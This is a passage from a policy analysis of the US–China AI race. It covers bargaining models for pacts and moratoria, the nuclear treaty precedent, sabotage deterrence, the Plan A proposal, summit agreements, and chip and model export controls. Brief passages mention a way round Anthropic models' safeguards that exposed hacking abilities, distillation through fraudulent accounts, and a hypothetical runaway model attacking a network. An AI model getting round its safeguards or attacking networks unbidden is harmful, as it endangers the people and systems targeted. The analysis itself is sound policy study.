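| 2 | 24% | −2.4 or −4.7 | 26.8 or 26.0 | Pact holds |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 or −8.2 | 26.8 or 27.3 | Leader stops sharing |

A follower one step behind has too good a chance of winning to give up the race. A follower three steps behind would gladly accept the pact, but a leader that far ahead has little to fear from a race and prefers to keep its discoveries. Both states want the pact only when the gap is two steps. With other values, both can want it at more than one intermediate gap.

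The pact needs a large prize, even though high stakes usually make rivals harder to reconcile. If losing lowered a state's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the follower would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would no longer fear defeat enough to share the prize in return for certainty. Even when only one step ahead, the leader would get 27.9 by breaking the pact and 26.8 by keeping it. A large prize makes the leader willing to share while the follower is still a threat, but it also makes a very close follower unwilling to stop.

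The profits from ordinary AI also affect whether a pact is possible. If they are small, a follower that is far enough behind stops racing, with or without a deal. If they are very large, neither state can resist doing its own research or keeping its discoveries, and no gap allows a pact. The middling gap matters when profits fall between these extremes. The model measures gaps in steps of knowledge, and nobody knows how many steps a six-month lead represents, so negotiators cannot use it to judge whether the present gap is suitable.

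### Cheating, and why money may not work

The basic model assumes that each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption by letting the follower do research in secret. The follower may then keep accepting the leader's technology while trying to overtake the leader, and a leader that expects this won't share. But under some conditions the follower doesn't benefit from secret research, for instance when transformative AI is probably far off or accidents would be very harmful. The pact can then survive without anyone monitoring the follower's research.

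The leader can also hide discoveries. The follower then cannot demand one step for every new step the leader makes, so in this version the leader hands over one step at fixed intervals. This deal can work, but bad luck can make it collapse. If the leader makes no discoveries for a long time, it runs out of steps to share, and the follower can't tell this from cheating. A proposal published in Lawfare addresses a similar problem, that a state could share an inferior model and keep its best one. Under the proposal, the United States and China would run a joint laboratory that stayed at the frontier, so neither would have to trust the other to hand over its best work. This helps only if the joint laboratory is the best in the world, and each country would have to give it talent and chips that it could have used at home.

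A leader could instead pay the follower to stop racing. In the model, this often fails where sharing technology works. The leader keeps improving while the follower stands still, and once the gap is wide enough, the follower can no longer threaten to resume the race. The leader then has no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this and resumes racing before it loses that threat. The leader expects this, so it may never agree to pay. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the follower close enough to be a threat. The main risk of sharing is that if the pact ends for some unforeseen reason, the race restarts with a stronger follower.

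### What the comparison with nuclear weapons supports

The paper's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and helps states run them safely. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology.

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the central ban in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but other countries objected that it would permanently divide the world into countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. In 1958, American intelligence had judged several of the objecting countries capable of building a bomb within ten years. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to offer more than they had planned, and the final treaty guaranteed access to peaceful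 nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager attribute this to the middling gap between the superpowers and the objectors, who were close enough to the bomb to demand something in return for giving it up, but not so close that they refused to stop. Of the roughly 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons, nine have them.

Historians dispute part of this account. Dane Swango, whose work Stafford and Trager discuss, argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it was not committed to rewarding states that gave up the bomb, and that it also helped some states that never signed. Some studies find that civilian nuclear assistance makes a state more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes it less likely. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a robust debate about whether the regime built around the IAEA has done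 more harm than good. American alliances also kept some countries from needing a bomb of their own.

The nuclear comparison supports the idea that states will give up a powerful technology in exchange for a related one, and that they can bargain for better terms when they are close to having it. It gives much less reason to expect China to accept such a deal on AI. Most of the states that gave up the bomb were smaller powers, and some had a superpower's protection. China was also behind in nuclear weapons, but it tested its own bomb in 1964, and the treaty then recognised it as one of five nuclear-armed states. Civilian and military nuclear work are also easier to separate than ordinary and dangerous AI research, which use the same chips and often the same models.

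### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues consider a moratorium on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. They ask whether each state might fear a disaster enough to stop without any payment or shared technology.

As before, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W (where W is the winner's advantage) and a disaster −C, and a state that wins by racing causes a disaster 15% of the time. Let p be a state's chance of winning if both pause, and q its higher chance if it races while the other pauses. Then its two choices are worth

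pause: p + (1 − p)(1 − W), race: q(0.85 − 0.15C) + (1 − q)(1 − W).

Pausing is at least as good when

C ≥ (W / 0.15)(1 − p/q) − 1.

The ratio p/q explains why a lead affects the two sides so differently. When there is little uncertainty and the winner takes everything (W = 1), racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the states are equal. If one state has a lead of 0.2, racing alone more than triples the follower's chance, from 12% to 38%, but raises the leader's only from 88% to 97%. The follower therefore has much more to gain from racing alone. The leader's gain of nine percentage points is not worth a 15% risk of disaster, so it will pause if the follower does, even if the only harm from a disaster would be the lost victory.

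A similar calculation gives each state's best choice when its rival races. Together they produce these outcomes:

| How bad a disaster is, if victory is worth 1 | Equal states | One state leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A lead removes the need for trust but makes the follower harder to persuade. So even within one model, a lead can help or hinder a moratorium, depending on how frightened the governments are.

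A smaller winner's advantage (W) makes agreement easier in both cases. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, perhaps because the leader credibly promises to share the benefits of superintelligence, the follower with a gap of 0.2 will join a pause once a disaster is about 2.2 times as bad as victory is good, rather than 3.6 times.

The leader's willingness to pause depends on the questionable assumption that, after a pause, one of the two states still builds superintelligence safely and wins. The leader can therefore pause and keep its 88% chance of victory, so in the original model it would pause however little it feared a disaster. In a real moratorium, neither state wins while it lasts. Suppose that stopping leaves both states with 0, and that a state which breaks the ban alone is sure to finish first. Breaking the ban is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so each state keeps to it only if a disaster is at least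 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. If both states value the present situation at half a victory, a disaster need only be 2.3 times as bad.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more afraid. They cite the public letters of 2023, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit and the safety institutes that followed. Much of this evidence predates the retreat from safety in 2025. In the model, C is the fear of whoever decides, which polls of the public don't measure. The incidents of summer 2026 probably increased that fear in many governments, but Trump still called existential risk from AI a hoax. The model also omits verification, though Roussel and colleagues recognise that a moratorium could be impractical without it.

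### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a doctrine from 2025, relies on threats instead of promises. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The doctrine is modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

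Suppose dominance would be worth 10 to a state and the project costs 4. If sabotage would stop the project seven times in ten, the expected value of trying is 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, so a rational state doesn't try. This calculation doesn't include the size of the lead. A follower too far behind to win a race may still be able to disable a data centre, so sabotage could restrain a leader that had no reason to keep Stafford and Trager's pact.

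The main objection is that nobody would know when to act. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a different plan that includes a similar threat, points out that radar can detect a nuclear missile launch. An equivalent warning for AI would require a panel of quarrelling experts to agree that a system had become dangerous. A bid for dominance may look much like an ordinary training run, so a state could attack a harmless project or wait too long to attack a dangerous one.

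Supporters can reply that sabotage, unlike a nuclear strike, can vary in severity. A state that is only fairly sure could delay a training run with a cyberattack and save stronger measures for clearer cases. Mistakes would then do less damage, but small attacks also deter less, and they give the government that suffers them a reason to hide its projects or strike back. Root's RAND paper, discussed earlier, found that the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry less stable. Deterrence would probably work better if inspectors could tell each side what the other was building, but inspections require the kind of cooperation that deterrence was meant to replace.

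### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down AI development together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The agreement begins with chips. The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, describes three steps:

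- The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
- They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
- They move those chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing.

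Development then continues under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on making superintelligence safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter version, also led by the United States and China. It would also use chip tracking and limits on training compute, but would halt dangerous advances and restrict research until development could continue safely.

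Plan A aims to have developers in several countries at the frontier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, wants companies to publish "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says that openness and a slower pace would let other companies and countries catch up, which he considers better than a few firms or governments controlling the strongest AI. Under the plan, the United States would therefore give up most of its lead.

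The plan cannot last indefinitely either. The AI Futures Project calculates that a state using the missing 1.5% of chips in secret would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI easier to train in a small hidden facility. And treaties break down, as the nuclear arms agreements between the United States and Russia did. If the deal broke down after years of growth, a much faster race could start because the world would have far more compute. The plan therefore requires both sides to be able to destroy the data centres built since the deal.

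*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. According to the critique, governments would not put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing how they would resolve such disputes. A president might also threaten to destroy the other side's compute over something unrelated to AI safety.

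Replying under the critique, one of Plan A's authors argued that openness and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present race, even if governments had to handle disputes case by case, and invited proposals for better institutions. The argument is fair as a comparison with an uncontrolled race, but it is less convincing as a reason for governments to sign, because the danger they would accept is more definite than the one they would avoid.

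The critique also argues that China would probably see no need for the deal, since it leads in many other industries and may not expect to fall behind in AI. The same author replied that if China did catch up, the United States would want a deal more, because "the party falling behind will have more reason to want a deal". But an agreement needs both parties, and if only the side that is behind wants one, China would refuse in place of the United States if it took the lead.

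Verification is the other large uncertainty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would install simple monitoring hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre, trusted by both sides, to run checks without revealing secrets. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1% to 1% more. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the parties would still have to trust the declarations, the hardware and the inspectors, and that by the project's own assessment many essential systems do not exist yet. In *additional research for plan a*, the project also acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret programmes. The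 estimates of 98.5% and a decade therefore need more support.

The authors give something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

### Far ahead or nearly equal

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win, because China would then have no better option and the United States could offer it a share of the benefits. The opposite view is that a state with a secure lead has no reason to limit itself, so serious bargaining starts only when the follower can threaten to catch up.

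The models give some support to each. In Stafford and Trager's example with a large prize, a follower far behind wants the pact but the leader won't keep it, which counts against waiting until victory is certain. A follower very close behind refuses the pact, which counts against waiting for equality. The model by Roussel and colleagues favours equal states when fear of disaster is moderate and unequal ones when it is high. A large lead also gives the leader more time to detect cheating, as explained above, but makes the leader's own promises harder to believe.

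The nuclear record fits the second view better. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It offered to give them up once an international agency controlled the technology, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries first limited their strategic missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side about 6,000 deployed warheads. But by then both countries could destroy each other, so an extra warhead was worth little. *The IAEA Solution* stresses that AI may be different, because each advance could still bring a large gain. Countries with nearly equal AI capabilities could therefore race each other instead of agreeing to limits.

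Kokotajlo compares Plan A with the nuclear case because in both the leading power restrains itself, but he notes that AI is far more dangerous to its owner than a nuclear arsenal. A leading state that believed this would have a reason to accept limits however large its lead, since the agreement would protect it from its own systems as well as its rival's. Governments' beliefs about the danger may matter more to a negotiation than the exact size of the lead.

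### The American and Chinese record

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement set no limit on developing AI, and neither side had to give up anything it was known to want.

The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The two governments announced new channels for consultation, but specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much these would achieve. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and wrote that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. Six days after leaving Beijing, Trump called off the signing of the order on 90-day testing.

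The most concrete step came in September, when Xi visited Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". An incident channel is useful even between hostile states, because if a runaway American model attacked a Chinese network, Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its working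 groups could keep disputes from escalating.

At the summit, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Within about a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails, and that the United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC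 that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work.

| Date | What the two governments agreed | Gap at about that time |
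|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Between 4 and 14 months |
| May 2026 | New channels for talks | About 8 months |
| September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | About 3% |
| November 2026 | Minimum guardrails and human involvement in military decisions | At least 12 points, on harder tests |

The September agreement came when the gap looked smallest, and the vaguer one in November came after new tests had made it look much larger. This is only weak evidence that near-equals bargain better, because the summer's incidents had just made an incident channel look necessary, and trade and other disputes shaped the timing of the summits. None of the four agreements limits how either country develops AI, so none required the leader to give up any of its lead or the follower to accept second place.

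The leaders' positions are better evidence. At both autumn summits the following state asked for controls and the leading state resisted them, as Plan A would predict. But China gives up little by calling for human control unless the call comes with inspections of Chinese laboratories. Trump also resisted binding rules at home, so his refusal may reflect a general dislike of regulation more than a calculation about the American lead.

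Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that the United States need not lose its lead by doing so, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress and would slow down too. If he is right, the leading state could begin without a treaty, and inspections could come later. But if Chinese developers can advance on their own, a leading state that moved first would give up months of its lead in the hope that China would follow.

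## How chip and model controls preserve a lead

How far Chinese developers can advance on their own depends largely on compute. Since October 2022, the United States has limited their supply of it through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or models to other countries. These controls can lengthen a lead even if the leader develops AI no faster, and they don't require the follower's consent.

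### From chipmaking tools to a longer lead

The controls start with the machines that make chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits, and export restrictions stop China from buying them. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that chips and the tools for making them were the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

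Without EUV machines, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million, according to Epoch AI. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the processor fast enough to avoid delays. US controls also cover HBM, and China makes little of its own.

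A developer with fewer and weaker chips can run fewer experiments. Anthropic argues that clever algorithms cannot make up for this, because finding them takes experiments that also need compute. Serving customers uses compute too, so a developer short of it must divide what it has between serving current customers and developing its next model. Its models then improve more slowly, and developers with more compute extend their lead.

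A rough calculation converts a shortage of compute into months. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, report that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Suppose that both countries know the same algorithms, but the follower's largest training run uses only 1/R of the leader's compute. If the follower's compute doesn't grow, it can match the leader's current model after

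8 × log₂ R months.

The follower's delay is eight months if the leader has twice as much compute and about 28 months if the leader has 11 times as much. If the follower's compute also doubles every eight months, the delays fall to four and 14 months.

By the same formula, the six-month lag that CAISI measured in June corresponds to a compute advantage of only 1.7 to 2.8 times. The American advantage in total compute is much larger, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways, such as evading the controls, copying American models or putting a larger share of their chips into their best model.

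### When AI does the research

Anthropic expects a compute lead to compound. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms and models, and those models then help build their successors.

This feedback widens the gap in ability, but it doesn't necessarily lengthen the lag in months. Suppose AI does part of the research, so each developer's ability grows by 5% a month. The leader starts at 100 and the follower, six months behind, at 75. A year later they are at 180 and 134. The gap has grown from 25 points to 46, but the follower is still six months behind because it passes through the same levels at the same speed as the leader did.

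The lag grows only if something slows the follower. If a chip shortage holds the follower's growth to 4% a month, it reaches only 119 after a year and is more than eight months behind. If the follower can use the leader's models for its own research, it gains some of the leader's speed, and the lag may shrink. Anthropic says Chinese developers already use American models this way.

Some evidence suggests that the feedback is strong. Amodei reported in September that AI's help in building its successors had drastically sped up progress. The top American model's lead over the best Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis index also grew in late 2026, but over only a few weeks and because of a single new model.

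There is weaker evidence that a compute lead makes rivals fall further behind over time. CAISI estimated in June that China's lag was no greater than its average up to the end of 2025. Electricity, capital and data may also be replacing chips as the limits on frontier computing, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. China is strong in electricity generation and, according to Chhabra, added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States.

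### US chip policy since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls, which have generally tightened, though with several reversals.

| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools going to China |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing |
| April 2025 | Government halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
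| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Government lets H20 sales resume |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 |
| January 2026 | BIS sets conditions for H200 sales |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The AI Diffusion Rule was an attempt to allocate advanced chips worldwide. It gave 18 close allies easy access, countries under a US arms embargo almost no access, and all other countries a limited amount of imported computing power. It also required licences to export the weights (trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to GAO, the US Congress's auditor, the main compliance date was 15 May 2025.

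The Trump administration dropped the rule that month. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. Allies with limited access had also objected.

Policy on sales to China changed even faster. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US limits. The government stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 2 December, Chhabra urged the administration not to allow exports of chips like the H200. Later that month Trump allowed them, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

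Under the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS reviews applications for such licences case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. China may receive at most half as many of each chip as American customers do. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS justifies these sales by citing the need to maintain American "technological superiority", which is also the usual argument for banning them.

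The rule of 19 November 2026 covers data centres that rent out American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of calculating speed. That equals about 570 of the most powerful chips that January's rule covers, less than 1% of the number in the 100,000-chip clusters now typical at the frontier. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

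The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This is unusual for a BIS regulation, and it came while members of Congress were accusing the Commerce Department of lax enforcement.

Nvidia has since gone further than the law requires. By 18 November it had stopped selling AI chips to China, although the US government still allowed some sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that Nvidia then announced that companies renting out its advanced chips would have to verify their users' identities and locations. On 3 December, senators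 questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

### How much compute each side has

The most quoted figures compare Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which is the source of these figures, deliberately made generous assumptions about Huawei. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, the total computing power of its chips would fall relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

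Epoch AI reached almost the same figure for 2026 by estimating how much memory Huawei could get. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, about a third of them with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Together, the chips are equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which date from 2022. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to about 23 million H100s.

| Comparison | Estimate | Source |
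|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, 2025 | 5% | Council on Foreign Relations |
| The same, 2026 | 4% | Council on Foreign Relations |
| The same, 2026 | Just under 4%, at most 6% | Epoch AI |
| The same, 2027 | 2% | Council on Foreign Relations |
| The same through 2028, using only Chinese memory | About 1% | Epoch AI |
| American compute compared with China's, if controls tighten | About 11 times | Study cited by Anthropic |

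Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's does not measure China's compute relative to America's, because Nvidia sells to many countries, Google and Amazon make their own chips, and Chinese developers use American chips as well as Huawei's. The elevenfold estimate is more relevant to the lead because it compares the compute the two countries could use, but it depends on the United States closing the gaps in its controls. Together the two countries hold about 90% of the compute for frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

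Estimates of the gap in chip production differ widely. Chhabra said that the best American-designed chips were four times as capable as China's and that production was probably about 100 times larger, a combined ratio of 400 to one. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and Huawei made 800,000, which is less than six times as many. Chhabra may have been counting only chips made entirely in China, since many of Huawei's contained parts from TSMC. Epoch AI's figures are the better guide because it shows how it reached them.

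Other analysts are more optimistic about China. According to Forkast, Bernstein Research forecasts that domestic suppliers will meet 55% of China's demand for AI chips by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and that their capacity will exceed demand by 2028. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese memory one product generation behind, whereas Epoch AI puts it two behind. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an earlier analysis, found that the gap in power between the best Chinese and Western chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold.

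That last trend seems to have reversed. Epoch AI now puts the gap between the two companies' best chips at nearly seven times on paper and expects it to reach about 17 times next year. More memory would help Huawei less than Futurum's argument implies. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China produced for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its chips would be so much weaker. Bernstein's forecast could still be right, since a country can supply its own market and remain far behind in total compute.

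### Smuggled chips, rented chips and copied models

Chips reach China illegally on a large scale. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that China has received restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, so this would be roughly 800,000 to 1.2 million chips. If each is at least as good as an H100, smugglers have brought in about as much computing power as Huawei will produce in 2026.

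Part of the evidence comes from public trade data. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. China counts goods by where they were made, while Taiwan counts them by their first destination, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears as trade between the two only in China's figures. This customs category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues find that servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests AI hardware. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate also rests on private data that their firm sells, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

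Renting chips abroad was legal because the controls covered chip sales but not the use of chips from another country. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres. BIS began to map such arrangements in August, after Kimi K3 was released, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, also came under suspicion over sales of remote access to Chinese firms.

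The November rule seems to have had an immediate effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. But a gap remains inside the United States, where Chinese companies may still build data centres and use them from abroad.

Distillation lets a follower get around chip controls by training on the answers of the leader's model, so that it benefits from the leader's compute. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. Google and OpenAI have also condemned the practice. A former ByteDance researcher described it as a shortcut that saves laboratories from building their own training data.

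Distillation still takes compute, so tighter chip controls would also limit it somewhat. Ding is sceptical of a crackdown on distillation. In ChinAI, he cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that Anthropic's broad definition of the problem could harm American AI developers. He also questions whether Anthropic is the right company to complain, given its $1.5 billion settlement over accusations that it pirated books.

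### Controls on the models themselves

Restricting who can query a model prevents followers without access from distilling it, which means training their own models on its answers. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, it gave defenders time to fix their software and also kept the model's answers from competitors. Chip controls take years to change what a follower can build, whereas restrictions on a model work from the day the model is released.

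On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed its own restriction, ordering Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the reported trigger was a way round the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

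Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 1 July, foreign users regained access to Fable, the more widely used model, with stricter safeguards. Legal commentators called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model. The government had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

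Tests of Kimi K3 in July gave a first indication of whether Mythos-level hacking ability had spread. On a set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 had no successes at the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target computer, while the most capable closed models averaged about 20. In a 32-step simulated break-in, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

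These results are consistent with the restriction working, but they don't show that it caused the gap. Mythos was only three months old, and Chinese models were about six months behind anyway. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Restricting a model prevents distillation but doesn't stop a follower from developing the same ability independently.

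### Will controls build up China's chip industry?

The most common objection to chip controls is that they create a protected market for Chinese suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Chinese companies now help finance Huawei with money they used to pay Nvidia.

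Supporters reply that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency and would have continued without the controls. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow that effort. Nvidia also lost ground while sales were legal. In May 2026, four months after the rule that allowed H200 sales, Huang said the company had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei.

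Both sides may be right about different periods. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, so the controls should preserve a compute lead for the rest of the decade. After that, the United States would have less leverage if China no longer needed foreign suppliers. That later loss would matter more if AI spreads slowly, as Ding argues.

### Do controls destroy the trust that agreements need?

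Ding's objection that chip controls make China less willing to cooperate on safety is harder to test. The November rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and they still agreed on minimum guardrails. This suggests that the controls did not prevent modest cooperation. But those guardrails required little of either country, and a treaty with inspections would need far more trust.

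Anthropic argues instead that a large American lead offers the best prospects for productive talks with China. The models of agreement only partly support this, because a leader that is far enough ahead has less reason to keep its promises. Chip controls could help an agreement more practically. A treaty based on counting chips would require information about where they are and who uses them, and Nvidia collects some of that information through its new checks on users.

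Controls can damage trust between allies too. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and even after that it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems. Woodward and Rogoyski expect repeated restrictions on AI models to have a similar effect, because "coercion invites exit". But most countries cannot afford to build a frontier model, so their most likely alternative is an open-weight model from China.

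### Encryption and the Cold War controls

As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the US government of the 1990s treated strong encryption as a weapon and limited its sale abroad. The policy failed. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared free software, and companies lobbied against the restrictions. The government had lifted most of them by 2000.

Western countries coordinated their Cold War controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). Unlike controls on AI models, these limits applied to machines and blueprints. A smuggler has to obtain and move every machine, but needs only one copy of a program to make more for users anywhere.

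| Object of control | Closest precedent | How others get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking tools | COCOM | Smuggling, resale and rental |
| Published model weights | Encryption | Copying at almost no cost |
| Access to a model on its developer's servers | GPS | False accounts, distillation and rival suppliers |

The encryption precedent is therefore a strong argument against controlling published weights but a weak one against controlling chips. Chips are even easier to control than most machines, because few companies can make the best ones. But controls like COCOM's need several governments to cooperate. The ban on EUV sales depends on the Netherlands, so American restrictions that anger allies could weaken the most effective part of the system. COCOM's existence also doesn't prove that such controls work. Woodward and Rogoyski cite it only as a forerunner of today's rules.

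### More lead, but perhaps more enmity

In the 2013 race model, safety equals the lead divided by enmity, so controls make the leader safer only if they raise the lead by a larger percentage than they raise enmity. For example, if the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.6, safety stays at 0.5. The follower's enmity matters most because the follower decides whether winning is worth cutting its own precautions.

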